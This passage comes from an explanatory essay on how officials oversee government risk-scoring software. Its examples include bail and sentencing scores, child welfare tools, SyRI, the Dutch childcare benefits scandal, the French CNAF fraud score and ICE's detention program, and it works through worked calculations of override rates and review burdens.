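The law had changed several things at once, and Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, tried to isolate the effect of the recommendation. She studied about 131,000 cases from March 2011 to June 2013, when the risk formula stayed the same, and compared the change in low- and moderate-risk cases with the change in high-risk cases. Decisions without money bail rose by about 50 per cent in the cases that now carried a recommendation. Some of that rise came from judges who had previously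 ignored the risk level. Albright estimated that judges already used the risk level in about 80 per cent of cases. After allowing for the rest, she attributed a 30 to 40 per cent rise in such decisions near the cut-off to the recommendation alone.

She then looked at people facing minor charges who had no risk factors. The low-risk label gave judges no new information about them, but decisions without money bail still rose by about 15 percentage points.

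Albright argues that the recommendation changed the consequences a judge would face for a mistake. The public can see the error when a judge releases someone who then commits a crime, but nobody finds out when a judge detains someone who would have caused no trouble. A judge who follows a recommendation to release can share the blame with the legislature. Albright could not observe the judges' motives, and some may have been trying to obey the new statute. Judges could override the recommendation with only a few words to the officer, such as "flight risk", so the effort probably doesn't explain much.

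Stevenson and Doleac found something similar among people convicted of rape in Virginia. The tool could only raise the upper end of the recommended sentence, but after it was introduced the imprisonment rate fell by five percentage points and sentences became about 24 per cent shorter. Several judges told them that a low score protected a lenient judge from criticism. For *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments*, Esthappan (2025) interviewed judges in four large US criminal courts and likewise found that they used scores strategically, to cope with conflicting pressures from their institutions. These interviews show that some judges think this way, but they don't measure how many decisions it changes.

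Immigration and Customs Enforcement, the US agency that detains and deports migrants, has used software to help decide whom to release. According to Albright, Hausman found in 2024 that the agency's release rate halved after the software stopped recommending release. The software's predictions changed at the same time, so the change in recommendations may not explain the whole drop.

The Kentucky cut-off was also a political choice. About 90 per cent of defendants counted as low or moderate risk, but judges had previously released only 32 per cent without requiring money bail. A cut-off that matched existing practice would have been about four points, not fourteen. The legislature could have chosen either one without changing the formula's predictions. A court that examined only the formula's accuracy would therefore have missed the part of the system that changed judges' decisions.

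### A randomised trial of a bail score

Statisticians can test the effect of a score more directly by randomly choosing the cases in which a judge sees it. Imai and colleagues (2020) did this in Dane County, Wisconsin, for *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*. At a first hearing after arrest, the judge decided whether to release the person without a deposit or require cash bail. In the randomly chosen cases, the judge received the Public Safety Assessment, which scores the risk that someone will miss court or commit a new crime.

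In preliminary data, the score had little overall effect on the judge's decisions. The researchers found only suggestive evidence that it made the judge more lenient towards women at every level of risk and stricter towards men it rated as risky. They found no substantial effect on racial differences. Their analysis also suggested that the tool's recommendations were harsher than necessary unless the county gave heavy weight to preventing missed hearings and new crimes.

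A later analysis of the trial, *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024), reports that the judge went against the recommendations in slightly more than 30 per cent of cases. The software hardly influenced the judge, even though the two usually agreed. Virginia's judges rejected most diversion recommendations but were still influenced by them. Wisconsin's corrections department expected its staff to disagree with COMPAS in about 10 per cent of cases, but the rate of disagreement shows neither whether staff would have decided differently without the score nor whether they were right to disagree.

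### Child welfare staff with wrong scores

None of these studies shows directly whether officials notice mistakes. This is hard to test with risk scores, because a rating of 70 per cent likely to reoffend can be correct even if the person does not reoffend. A software fault in an American child welfare office gave researchers a rare chance to test it. Call workers there used a score based on family records to help decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. For a time, the software miscalculated some inputs from the family's child welfare history, so the score shown differed from the one the formula should have produced.

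De-Arteaga and colleagues (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, worked out the correct scores afterwards and compared them with what the workers had done. When the displayed score was too low, workers were more likely to send the case for investigation than when the same score was correct. Social workers who then visited the families often agreed with them. Among investigated cases with a displayed score between 11 and 15 that should have been higher, more than half led to services for the family. According to the summary of the study in *The State of AI Ethics Report (October 2020)* (2020), the workers who referred the cases could make these decisions because they could open the data systems and see the correct history.

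Decisions seem to have improved after the tool was introduced. Before then, 18 per cent of investigated reports led to a new case for services and 19 per cent joined a case that was already open. These figures rose to 21 and 23 per cent. This finding is weaker, because other things may have changed over the same period. No social worker visited the families whose reports the call workers rejected, so the figures cannot show how many children the workers wrongly left out.

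More recent evidence from child protection is mixed. *Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State* (Haim and Vaithianathan, 2026) covers a large county in the western United States and uses about 130,000 records, each pairing a child with a report. Teams of a supervisor and up to three caseworkers had an hour to discuss up to four reports. From December 2021, the supervisor could see a score from one to twenty that predicted whether the child would be removed from home within two years. Because of a technical limitation, the score could appear in morning sessions but not in afternoon ones.

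The researchers found small effects that faded with time. They summarise the main effect as fewer investigations of low-risk families, but a passage in their results describes an increase, so even the direction is uncertain. They also lacked reliable records of which sessions before the launch took place in the morning, so it is hard to rule out that the two sets of teams already differed before then. By contrast, according to Haim and Vaithianathan, Grimon and Mills found more accurate decisions and fewer injuries reported by hospitals in a randomised trial of a similar tool, published in 2025.

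The western county's score was based on the family's past and deliberately excluded the new allegation. Caseworkers who overrode a low score because a teacher had just reported a serious injury would have been using information the software didn't have. A high override rate may therefore be normal in a well-run agency whose software uses only part of the file.

### Following the machine, and following it selectively

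Automation bias and lack of time are two reasons to doubt that officials usually catch the software's errors. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) adds that some officials may follow the computer to reduce their personal responsibility. Training might help an official who trusts a score too much, but one with four minutes per file needs more time, and one who fears blame needs a supervisor who defends reasonable decisions to depart from the software.

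Selective adherence means following advice more readily when it agrees with a stereotype about the person's group. It can do harm even when officials often override the software, because some groups benefit from the overrides more than others. In Virginia, judges were more likely to be lenient with white defendants who had high risk scores than with black defendants who had the same scores. After the tool was introduced, racial disparities did not measurably change statewide, but they grew in the courts that responded to it most. This looks like selective adherence, although sentencing records cannot show what a judge believed.

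Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc ran three experiments in the Netherlands for *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (2022), testing whether people defer to algorithms and whether they favor advice that matches stereotypes. When other information cast doubt on a prediction, participants were no more likely to follow it if it came from an algorithm than if it came from a human expert. In one experiment they were more likely to follow advice that matched a group stereotype, whatever its source. This pattern did not reappear among civil servants tested shortly after a scandal over discrimination in Dutch childcare benefits, which the researchers suggested had made officials more alert. Such experiments isolate a cause better than court records do, but participants face no queue of real cases and no consequences for mistakes.

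### What an override rate leaves out

To work out what share of the software's mistakes officials catch, researchers also have to count the mistakes they miss. Suppose officials at the agency that handled Maria Lund's claim review 10,000 refusals produced by its software. Of these, 800 are wrong because the law entitles the claimants to the benefit. The officials reverse 200 of the wrong refusals and, by mistake, 92 of the correct ones.

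Officials have overridden the software 292 times, a rate of 2.9 per cent. They have caught a quarter of its errors, but 600 people who qualify still have no benefit. They have also granted it to 92 people who do not qualify, so 692 decisions are now wrong, compared with 800 without review.

The table varies the share of errors that reviewers catch and assumes that they mistakenly reverse 92 right refusals each time.

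| Wrong refusals caught | Override rate | Wrong refusals that stand | All wrong decisions after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% (80) | 1.7% | 720 | 812 |
| 25% (200) | 2.9% | 600 | 692 |
| 50% (400) | 4.9% | 400 | 492 |
| 90% (720) | 8.1% | 80 | 172 |

If reviewers catch 10 per cent of the errors, review produces more errors than it removes. It breaks even at 92 caught errors, or 11.5 per cent. This count treats a mistaken grant and a mistaken refusal as equally serious, although a claimant may lose her home after a refusal. An agency that gave more weight to wrongful refusals might find review worthwhile even at 10 per cent.

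The override rate alone is not enough to distinguish these situations, because it doesn't show which refusals the reviewers reversed. The rate would be 2.9 per cent if all 292 overrides had corrected errors, leaving 508 wrong refusals. It would also be 2.9 per cent if all 292 had been mistakes, leaving all 800 wrong refusals in place and adding 292 wrongful grants.

Appeals provide some information, but many people never appeal. A better check would be to draw 500 files at random from the 9,708 refusals that reviewers left alone and have experienced staff decide them again without seeing the software's result. In this example, they should find about 31 wrong refusals, which would suggest roughly 600 among all 9,708. The agency could then use that figure and the number of errors reviewers caught to estimate its catch rate. Because the staff could also make mistakes, two of them should probably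 decide each file independently.

Such a check measures how well officials correct the software, while the comparison around a cut-off measures how much the software influences their decisions. Software can strongly influence officials who still catch most of its errors, if the errors are easy to see. The field studies above cover scores, rankings and tick boxes. An official who receives a refusal letter drafted by a language model also has to find mistakes in the stated reasons, and may catch more or fewer mistakes than the officials in those studies.

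### Whether oversight rules legitimise poor tools

Many governments require a person to review or approve what software produces. Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, argues that this requirement often makes matters worse. He finds that the great majority of studies suggest that people cannot reliably protect others from an algorithm's errors, biases and inflexibility. Requiring oversight therefore gives agencies a false sense of security, so they adopt tools they might otherwise have rejected. It also makes vendors and policymakers less accountable. If the agency refuses Lund in error, it can blame the caseworker for not noticing, even if the caseworker had no realistic chance of doing so.

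*Loomis* fits the second part of his argument fairly well. The court accepted a tool whose accuracy it could not assess, partly because the judge had discretion, but its only evidence that this discretion protected defendants was one judge's account of one sentencing decision.

The child welfare study is the clearest evidence that people can sometimes catch the software's errors. Its workers had the original records, experience with similar families and the freedom to disagree, and the fault affected inputs that they could check. If the formula had instead given too much weight to an accurate fact about a family, the workers could not have found the error in the records, just as Loomis's 21 answers did not show how COMPAS weighed them. Under good conditions, people can apparently catch faulty inputs, but the agency has to test the formula to find faulty weights.

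Evidence from Virginia complicates Green's point about inflexibility. Judges there softened the effect of a formula that treated youth mainly as a danger, and without them the system would have been considerably harsher towards defendants under 23. But they were also more lenient to white defendants than to black defendants with identical high scores. Removing the judges would have ended both kinds of departure. The studies therefore do not support replacing officials with software simply because officials are poor at correcting it.

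Green proposes that agencies should have to justify using an algorithm at all, and produce evidence that any human oversight they promise will work, before the public has a say on whether they may adopt it. This seems a reasonable burden for an agency that relies on its officials as a safeguard. The agency could run a trial in which officials review files that contain known errors, then check a random sample of real decisions once the system is in use. A trial alone would not be enough, because officials' behaviour changes over time. The software's influence weakened in Virginia, in Kentucky and in the western child protection county.

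## Fraud risk scores: high stakes without an automated decision

Software that looks for benefit fraud can flag people nobody has reported, whereas in the child welfare office where workers caught the software's faulty scores, someone had already reported each family.

Suppose Maria Lund has won her appeal and now receives her disability benefit. The agency links her file to tax, housing and vehicle records, and a program gives her points for features that were common in past cases of fraud or overpayment, such as two changes of address in a year. The program ranks all the agency's claimants by score and sends the 400 highest-scoring files, including Lund's, to investigators. The investigators ask her for bank statements, may visit her home, and decide whether to change her payments.

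In Coglianese's grid, this system would count as decision support, the role he expects to provoke the least opposition. That fits the decision about Lund's benefit, since an investigator weighs the evidence first. But the agency also decided to investigate her, and no official considered whether it should. If investigators simply work through the list, the software's output is determinative for the investigation, though not for the benefit.

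An investigation is a burden even when it finds nothing. A check by France's family benefits offices can involve home visits, demands for personal documents, questions to neighbours and the suspension of payments, according to Génération-NT's *L'algorithme de la CAF est désormais dans le viseur de 25 organisations*. Unlike Loomis, who saw the answers behind his scores, a claimant who doesn't know that a score prompted the check cannot correct the record that raised the score, and she has no decision to appeal.

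Mistakes also tend to fall on the same people. A program that adds points to the risk score for irregular earnings will flag thousands of households that have them, and may flag the same households again the following month.

### SyRI and the right to private life

Dutch agencies linked records to find fraud for years before a statute dealt specifically with the practice. In one project that began in 2005, they used water consumption figures to check the living arrangements of people on social assistance in 65 municipalities. From January 2014 the law allowed two or more public bodies, such as a municipality and the tax administration, to ask the Minister of Social Affairs to run a project with SyRI (Systeem Risico Indicatie, or system risk indication). They could draw on seventeen categories of data, including work, taxes, property, debts, education, pensions and past penalties. A project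 had four stages:

1. A foundation that handles data for municipalities combined the files and replaced names, addresses and citizen numbers with codes.
2. Its software compared each record with a risk model. Each indicator carried points, with more for an improbable one, and a total that reached a preset cut-off produced a potential hit.
3. The foundation decoded the hits, and analysts at the social affairs inspectorate looked for false ones and judged which people were worth investigating.
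4. The minister sent a "risk report" on each of those people to the bodies that had asked for the project and, on request, to the police and prosecutors.

The government gave parliament a few examples of indicators, such as a bank balance that had grown exponentially in a year, or several lock-up garages and several newly registered vehicles in one person's name. The agencies could not use a risk report as the only basis for a penalty, so officials still had to investigate and decide. But a report could stay on a register for two years, and the law did not require anyone to tell its subject. The minister announced each project in the Government Gazette, and people could ask whether the register held a report about them.

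A coalition of civil society groups sued the state in 2018, and the country's largest trade union federation joined them. They won in February 2020. The Hague District Court's ruling, *SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights* (2020), rests on Article 8 of the Convention, which protects private and family life. A state may interfere with that right if the interference has a basis in law and is necessary in a democratic society for a purpose such as the country's economic wellbeing.

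The judges accepted much of the state's case. They agreed that fraud was a pressing social need, citing undisputed estimates of €153 million in social security fraud and between €500 million and €1 billion in welfare fraud. They did not require proof in advance that SyRI worked, and they assumed that it did not yet use deep learning, though the law allowed it. They still ruled against the law because it did not fairly balance fighting fraud against the intrusion into private life.

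The state's lawyers had stressed that officials would examine any discrepancy before making a decision with legal consequences. The judges replied that a risk report significantly affected a person's private life even if no investigation or penalty followed. They did not decide whether the report counted as an automated decision under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, because they could weigh the intrusion under Article 8 without settling that question.

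The state's secrecy counted heavily against it. Its lawyers described the model as a simple decision tree that compared existing facts, but refused to disclose the indicators in case people changed their behaviour to avoid them. The court therefore could not verify the description, and the judges found it hard to see how anyone could defend themselves against a risk report. They also saw a risk that SyRI would make links based on low socio-economic status or an immigration background, particularly as the state had used it only in what it called problem districts. They objected that nobody outside the system could tell whether its safeguards prevented discrimination, though they did not find that SyRI had discriminated. The analysts' check for false hits did not solve this, because the method of final selection was also secret.

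The breadth of the data was also a problem. The judges found it "hard to imagine" any personal data that SyRI could not process. Each agency judged only whether its own files were necessary, and no independent body reviewed the combined data in advance.

The court declared that the provisions on SyRI had no binding effect, but left in place agencies' general power to share data to fight fraud. It also said that using risk profiles to choose cases for inspection does not in itself breach Article 8. Earlier Dutch rulings had accepted selections that used limited data and objective criteria. A strong independent audit might have been enough without publishing the model, because the judges objected to secrecy that no other legal safeguards made up for.

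The state had run only five projects under the law, and the claimants did not have to prove that anyone had been wrongly penalised. They challenged the state's power to examine whole neighbourhoods by a method that nobody could inspect. Coglianese's two factors would not have predicted this challenge well, unless the stakes include the intrusion on everyone whose data the system uses.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

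The Dutch childcare benefits scandal involved a different system and did far more damage. The tax administration paid parents an advance towards the cost of childcare and reclaimed it if they turned out not to qualify. During the 2010s it wrongly treated thousands of parents as fraudsters and demanded repayments that often ran to tens of thousands of euros. Families lost homes and went deep into debt. In December 2020 a parliamentary committee concluded that the state had violated fundamental principles of the rule of law, and the government resigned the following month.

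The tax administration used a risk classification model to score applications and sent the highest-scoring ones to staff for a manual check. One of the indicators was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. The Dutch data protection authority found in 2020 that this use of nationality was unlawful and discriminatory. Staff did not learn why an application had scored highly, which made it hard for them to notice when the reason for suspicion was weak.

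Other parents came under suspicion without any score. A fraud team investigated childminding agencies and could stop payments to all the parents who used an agency it distrusted. In 2014 it did this to more than 200 families who used an agency in Eindhoven. Officials asked parents for documents without saying which ones were missing, and in some cases kept relevant papers from the courts. They also labelled many parents as having acted with intent or gross negligence, and those parents lost the right to an affordable repayment plan.

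The recovery rule left parents with ruinous debts for small faults. If a mother received €12,000 in a year and could not prove that she had paid the last €300 of her own share of the fees, the tax administration would reclaim the full €12,000. The Council of State, the highest administrative court, accepted this reading of the statute until October 2019, when it ruled that the law allowed the administration to reclaim a proportionate amount.

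Removing nationality from the model, or scrapping the model, would have ended one discriminatory way of choosing files. The Eindhoven families would still have lost their payments, because officials had selected them as a group. If the courts had required proportionate recovery from the start, many parents would have owed a few hundred euros, although the selection would still have been discriminatory. It is still uncertain what share of the victims the model brought to officials' attention. The model exposed some groups to a harsh process more often than others, but people and rules made the process harsh. An agency that assesses only its scoring software would miss most of what went wrong.

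### The French family benefits score

France's family benefits fund, Cnaf, runs a larger system than SyRI was. Each month it analyses data on more than 32 million people and calculates over 13 million scores, according to *CNAF's discriminatory scoring algorithm* (2026), by the digital rights group La Quadrature du Net. The group lists low income, unemployment, and receipt of the minimum income benefit or a disability benefit among the features that raise a score.

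When campaigners requested the source code, Cnaf refused, arguing that disclosure would undermine the fight against fraud. In December 2022, the commission that advises on access to official documents agreed that Cnaf could withhold the current version, but said it should release old ones. In 2023, Cnaf handed over the 2011 and 2014 versions with some criteria blacked out, as one of the campaigners' lawyers told the magazine Viva in *La Quadrature du Net dénonce l'algorithme de la CNAF*. The campaigners then ran simulations, which showed that scores rose as a household accumulated signs of poverty.

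Fifteen organisations brought the case (La Quadrature du Net, *Application Instituting Proceedings*, 2024) to the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, and ten more had joined by January 2026. They argue that the system breaches data protection law and discriminates. According to Génération-NT, France's human rights ombudsman, the Défenseur des droits, told the court that the tool appeared to subject the poorest people to excessive checks and that "a presumption of indirect discrimination seems established". Indirect discrimination occurs when an apparently neutral rule puts a protected group at a disadvantage without adequate justification. If the court presumes it, the agency must justify the difference.

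Figures from the fund itself, which appear in Clubic's *France Travail veut utiliser l'IA pour profiler des millions de demandeurs d'emploi*, show how large that difference is:

| | Share of recipients | Share of checks prompted by the score |
|---|---|---|
| Households headed by an unemployed person | 10% | 22% |
| Recipients of the minimum income benefit | 13% | 51% |
| Single-parent families | 16% | 49% |

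The table shows who is checked but not how often the checks were mistaken. People on the minimum income benefit must declare their income every quarter, which gives them more chances to make an error, so part of the gap may reflect real overpayments. Even so, a single parent with correct declarations is probably much more likely to be checked than a couple with correct declarations.

Cnaf argues that the score only helps its staff. Clubic's *La CAF révèle enfin comment fonctionne l'algorithme qui déclenche les contrôles* (2026) reports that the score looks for overpayments likely to exceed €600 over six months, and that a human inspector decides whether to open a check. It also reports that fewer than 1 per cent of the 31.5 million checks in 2024 used the score, which could still mean up to 315,000 checks. The 31.5 million checks amount to more than two for each of the 13.8 million households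 the fund pays, so most are presumably quick data comparisons rather than inspections. Cnaf says it detected €508.8 million of fraud in 2025, up from €449.2 million in 2024, but this covers every kind of check and does not show what the score contributed.

At a meeting recorded by Cnaf (2025), an ethics working group advising the fund warned of a real risk that a court would treat the score as an automated decision if it proved decisive, even with an official involved. The EU's Court of Justice had taken a similar view in 2023 of credit scores that lenders relied on heavily. Whether the French score is decisive depends on how often inspectors decline to check a file with a high score, which the 1 per cent figure does not measure.

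On 15 January 2026 Cnaf published the source code of a new model, which reportedly leaves out nationality and address. Publication answers one of the main objections to SyRI, but it also lets critics challenge specific features of the model. Households now receive income declarations that the state has already filled in. A household that lowers the figure by €150 in at least two quarterly declarations is 2.9 times as likely to enter the target group, according to Cnaf (2025). The fund says that such corrections are rare and usually wrong, but the few households that are right also become more likely to be checked.

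The new model also complicates the lawsuit. In observations filed in February, La Quadrature du Net (2026) pointed out that the lawsuit challenges a decision about the 2018 model, which Cnaf had used until January and had not yet released despite the group's request. The claimants want the Conseil d'État to refer the case to the EU's Court of Justice. They expected a hearing in spring 2026, but there seems to have been no ruling by early October.

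France's employment agency, France Travail, is testing a model that flags jobseekers whose search for work needs checking. Journal de l'économie's *France Travail utilise désormais un algorithme pour noter chaque demandeur d'emploi* (2026) reports that the agency trained the model on 60,000 past checks and that the model uses 26 variables, including whether the person has a CV online. According to Clubic, the first version flagged people on the lowest incomes more often. The agency says it corrected this by removing the previous wage from the data and balancing incomes among the selected files.

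Critics say that a model trained on past checks repeats old prejudices. Checking a group more often does not by itself raise its predicted risk, because a model can learn the proportion of checks that found a fault rather than the number. The predictions are distorted if inspectors found fault with some groups more readily, or if the people they chose to check were not typical of their group. Checking a random sample of people would reveal the problem with who was chosen, but not the inspectors' bias in finding fault.

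### Universal Credit reviews in the United Kingdom

Britain's Department for Work and Pensions is testing a machine learning model that helps choose which Universal Credit claims to review under its Targeted Case Review programme. Universal Credit is the main benefit for working-age people on low incomes. IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* quotes a spokesperson saying that decisions on the selected cases "will always be made by a DWP member of staff". The department credits the review programme with saving £1.7 billion, and says that some of the model's criteria must stay confidential.

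The Administrative Fairness Lab, a research group, replied that only 21 per cent of reviews find a payment error and that earlier tools at the department had disproportionately flagged older, disabled and non-UK claimants. The 21 per cent figure describes reviews in the programme, not results from the new model. For every error found, almost four people with correct claims go through a review. Whether that is too many depends partly on how often a random review would find an error. The department already examines a random sample of claims each year to estimate fraud and error, so it could publish the comparison.

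The department's promise that staff decide rules out an arrangement like Michigan's, where software itself issued findings of fraud. The promise does not settle how much evidence staff need before asking a claimant to prove her entitlement again. The same question arises with a new power to make banks flag benefit recipients who may have undeclared savings or have stayed abroad too long. In the Department for Work and Pensions' *Government unleashes £1.2 billion crackdown as part of anti-fraud drive*, officials say that a flag does not indicate fraud, but this may not reassure a claimant who receives a letter because of one.

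### When a score spares innocent people

An agency that is going to investigate some people anyway has to choose them somehow, and using a score may lead it to investigate fewer innocent people than chance or an official's intuition would. Suppose an agency pays 100,000 claimants, 5,000 of the claims are wrong, and it can review 4,000 a year. Among the 20,000 claimants with irregular earnings, 10 per cent of claims are wrong, compared with 3.75 per cent among the other 80,000. The score finds an error in one review out of five in both groups, but 3,000 of the 4,000 cases it selects are people with irregular earnings.

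| | Random selection | Selection by score |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong claims found | 200 | 800 |
| People with correct claims who face a review | 3,800 | 3,200 |
| Of those with irregular earnings | 720 of 18,000 (4%) | 2,400 of 18,000 (13%) |
| Of everyone else | 3,080 of 77,000 (4%) | 800 of 77,000 (1%) |

In 4,000 reviews, the score finds 800 errors and random selection finds 200, so the agency reviews 600 fewer correct claims when it uses the score. To find 800 errors at random, it would have to review 16,000 claims, 15,200 of them correct. In general, if a proportion *h* of reviews finds an error, the agency reviews (1 − *h*)/*h* correct claims for each error it finds, which is 19 at a hit rate of 5 per cent and 4 at 20 per cent. For a fixed number of reviews, or a fixed number of errors to find, the method with the higher hit rate always burdens fewer innocent people. If experienced investigators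 choosing claims by intuition had a hit rate of 25 per cent, they would do better than the score.

But the gain can disappear if the agency uses the better tool to do more reviews. At a hit rate of 20 per cent, more than 4,750 reviews would put more innocent people under review than the 3,800 under random selection. France Travail made 730,000 checks in 2025, and the French government wants 1.5 million in 2027. Even if everyone checked in 2025 had been blameless, at least 51 per cent of the checks in 2027 would have to find a fault to keep the number of blameless people checked from rising.

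The score reduces the total number of innocent people reviewed but leaves some of them worse off. In the example, a person with irregular earnings and a correct claim is more than three times as likely to face a review under the score as under random selection. As with COMPAS, a score can be equally accurate in both groups while most of its mistakes fall on one of them. The agency could limit the number of reviews in each group, but it would then usually find fewer errors for the same work.

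The calculation also assumes that a review correctly identifies a wrong claim and that every review burdens the claimant equally. The first assumption does not hold in the childcare scandal, because officials who recorded a parent as a fraudster would have counted a wrongful accusation as a correct detection. The second does not hold either if agencies run their reviews differently. If an agency keeps paying claimants and tells them exactly what to send, most of the 3,200 unnecessary reviews amount to an unwelcome letter, but if it suspends payments first, 3,200 people go without income they were entitled to.

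## Default outputs: results that stand unless an official changes them

An investigator has to do more work on a fraud score before anyone's payments change, but an official has to act on a default output only if they disagree with it. When the software refused Maria Lund's benefit by default, her caseworker had five days to step in before the refusal left his queue.

### What it costs to disagree

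Whoever designs that queue has to make several decisions that disability law leaves open. One is whether to fill in the result in advance or leave the field blank. Another is whether to make disagreeing slower than accepting, which takes a single click, by requiring a written reason, a choice from a list of categories or a supervisor's consent. The designer also decides what happens to a file that nobody has opened when the five days run out.

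These details limit how often an official can disagree, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose Lund's caseworker receives 200 refusals in a 480-minute working day. He spends a minute looking at each file, and another 20 minutes writing and explaining for each refusal he overturns. Looking at the files takes 200 minutes, which leaves him enough time to overturn 14 refusals. If 8 per cent of refusals are wrong, as in the earlier example of 10,000, about 16 of his 200 are wrong, so he cannot correct them all even if he recognises every one at a glance.

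An official who has *T* minutes for *N* files, looks at each file for *a* minutes, and needs *d* more minutes to change a result can change at most (*T* − *aN*)/*d* results.

| Minutes spent looking at each file | Minutes left for departures | Refusals he can overturn |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 280 | 14 |
| 1.5 | 180 | 9 |
| 2 | 80 | 4 |
| 2.4 | 0 | 0 |

A caseworker who reads more carefully notices more mistakes but has less time to correct them. Training would not raise these limits, but a shorter form would. If each override took 10 minutes and he spent a minute reading each file, he could overturn 28 refusals. The agency can truthfully say that he is free to override the software, but the software's output decides nearly every case.

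There is a good argument for requiring officials to explain why they depart from the software's result. Virginia's judges were more lenient with white defendants than with black defendants who had the same high scores, and written reasons might have exposed or discouraged that. But if only departures need reasons, the record won't show whether officials thought about the cases in which they agreed with the software. A supervisor who audits the caseworker will find explanations for the 14 refusals the caseworker overturned and none for the other 186.

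A designer could ask officials for a short reason whether they keep or change the software's result, or have them record their own view before seeing it. Recording a view first takes about as long as deciding without the software, so an agency might do it only for a sample of cases. The agency could also change which result stands when nobody acts. If approvals took effect by default and refusals waited for an official, an unnoticed error would more often lose the agency money than deprive a claimant of income.

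The outputs of many tools take effect only when an official clicks to accept them, so the tools are formally decision support. If officials click with little review, the results are much the same as if the outputs stood by default.

### A tool that stopped recommending release

US immigration law allows officers to release many of the people they arrest while deportation proceedings continue. To be released, a person must convince an officer that he is not dangerous and will attend his hearings. Since 2013, officers at Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) have used a program called the Risk Classification Assessment, which scores both risks. Originally, it could recommend release without payment, release on bond, detention without bond, or referral to a supervisor.

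ICE removed the program's bond recommendation in about 2015 and its release recommendation in June 2017, according to Hellerstein's (2020) *Opinion & Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for a Preliminary Injunction*. After that, the program either recommended detention or referred the case to a supervisor. Officers could still release anyone the law allowed, and an official still made the final decision.

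ICE also changed the scoring, as the detainees' lawyers found when they obtained the points table. Belsher, Hodgson and colleagues (2020) explained in *Memorandum of Law in Support of Motion to Enforce the Preliminary Injunction* that a total of ten points put a person in the high-risk category. Before June 2017, someone who had entered the country unlawfully after 2014 received 14 points, someone who had done so earlier received none, and someone whose entry date was unknown received one. Afterwards, everyone in these groups appears to have received 14. A man who had crossed the border twenty years before could thus go from zero to 14 points on this question, enough to put him in the high-risk category, though nothing about him had changed. ICE told its field offices by email that the program's recommendations would now comply with President Trump's 2017 executive orders on immigration enforcement.

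In February 2020, Jose Velesaca, an Ecuadorian living in New York, sued on behalf of people whom ICE's New York office had detained without bond. Abraham Uzategui, from Peru, joined him in March. They alleged that the office had adopted an unannounced policy of releasing almost nobody. Their main evidence came from ICE's own records, which civil liberties lawyers had obtained through a freedom of information lawsuit. David Hausman, then a doctoral student in political science, compared the New York office's decisions before and after the June 2017 change:

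| | January 2013 to 5 June 2017 | 6 June 2017 to September 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| All cases: released | 16% | under 2% |
| All cases: bond set | 13% | under 0.1% |
| Rated low risk on both counts: released | 40% | 3% |
| Rated low risk on both counts: bond set | 7% | 1% |
| Rated low risk on both counts: detained without bond | 53% | 96% |

The low-risk rows cover slightly different kinds of people, because ICE had made a low rating harder to get. The share of cases rated low fell from about 6.5 per cent to 4.7 per cent. The stricter test should have left a safer group, so the rise in detention among them is even harder to attribute to risk.

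ICE's lawyers denied that the policy existed. They argued that the decision was "squarely in the hands of ICE personnel" because a supervisor made the final call after using the program. William Joyce, a deputy director of the New York office, declared that his staff considered each person individually and that most of the people they arrested had criminal convictions or pending charges. Alvin Hellerstein, the federal judge in Manhattan who heard the case, replied that ICE had not shown any sudden change in that proportion in 2017. The records showed that arrests of people without a criminal background had risen.

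Hellerstein granted a preliminary injunction, an order that applies while a case continues, on 31 March 2020. Such an injunction rests on what the plaintiffs are likely to prove, so his finding that the policy existed was provisional. ICE hadn't argued that a blanket policy would be lawful. Immigration law and ICE's regulations require an individual assessment, and an agency that changes its policy has to acknowledge and explain the change. He therefore forbade the New York office to treat people more strictly than it had before 6 June 2017.

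Federal law bars courts from reviewing an officer's discretionary decision to detain a particular person, so Velesaca could not have won by arguing that his own detention was a misjudgement. An immigration judge had refused him bond because of his drink-driving record. The lawsuit succeeded because it challenged the policy, with evidence from thousands of decisions that no single file could have provided. In *Loomis*, the Wisconsin court had only Judge Horne's statement that the score had made no difference. Joyce similarly claimed that officers considered each person individually, but Hellerstein could compare that claim with six years of results.

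The ruling does not establish that the program caused the detentions. Hausman later found that releases across the agency fell by about half after the program stopped recommending them, whereas in New York they almost disappeared. ICE's lawyers pointed out that officers had begun to depart from the program's recommendations more often. The most likely explanation is that managers who wanted fewer releases changed both the software and the office's practice. Coglianese's grid would classify the program as high-stakes decision support both before and after June 2017, because an official could overrule it and liberty was at stake. The grid would not reflect ICE's decision to delete two of the four possible recommendations.

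### Reminding officers that they decide

Hellerstein's injunction did not specifically mention the program. ICE asked him to replace the injunction's terms with a ban on denying release "without making individualized determinations", but he rejected that wording as useless because it did not identify the unlawful conduct. The agency appealed in July 2020 and withdrew the appeal in October, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Velesaca v. Decker*. In November, Judith Almodovar, an official in the New York office, testified that her colleagues were still using the altered program and considering its recommendations. She said the office had added a worksheet on which officers recorded their reasoning but had not changed how they decided.

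The detainees' lawyers asked for the pre-2017 version of the program but did not get it in the March 2022 settlement, which included no admission of wrongdoing. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order of Dismissal and Settlement* (2022) left ICE free to change the program and did not require it to restore the missing recommendations. ICE had to instruct New York officers in writing that release and bond "are always available on a case-by-case basis" and that the program "is not the final decisionmaker". The settlement also required training, a notice to each detainee, and a completed worksheet for each decision.

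ICE also agreed to send the detainees' lawyers quarterly data for three years. For each person, the data included the two risk scores, the program's recommendation, whether the officer and then the supervisor agreed with it, and the final decision. Agencies rarely record this much about how their staff respond to software, and even more rarely share it with opposing lawyers.

Between March 2022 and February 2025, the office released 0.8 per cent of the people covered and set a bond for another 0.4 per cent, Newsday reported. The detainees' lawyers returned to court after ICE's data revealed the pattern, according to *Federal Judge Orders ICE to Follow the Law*, an account by The Bronx Defenders, one of the two organisations that represent the detainees. In August 2025, Hellerstein ruled that ICE was violating the settlement, since the statistics showed no measurable change in its practices.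 He ordered the agency to draw up a compliance plan with the lawyers and extended the monitoring by a day for every day that ICE failed to comply.

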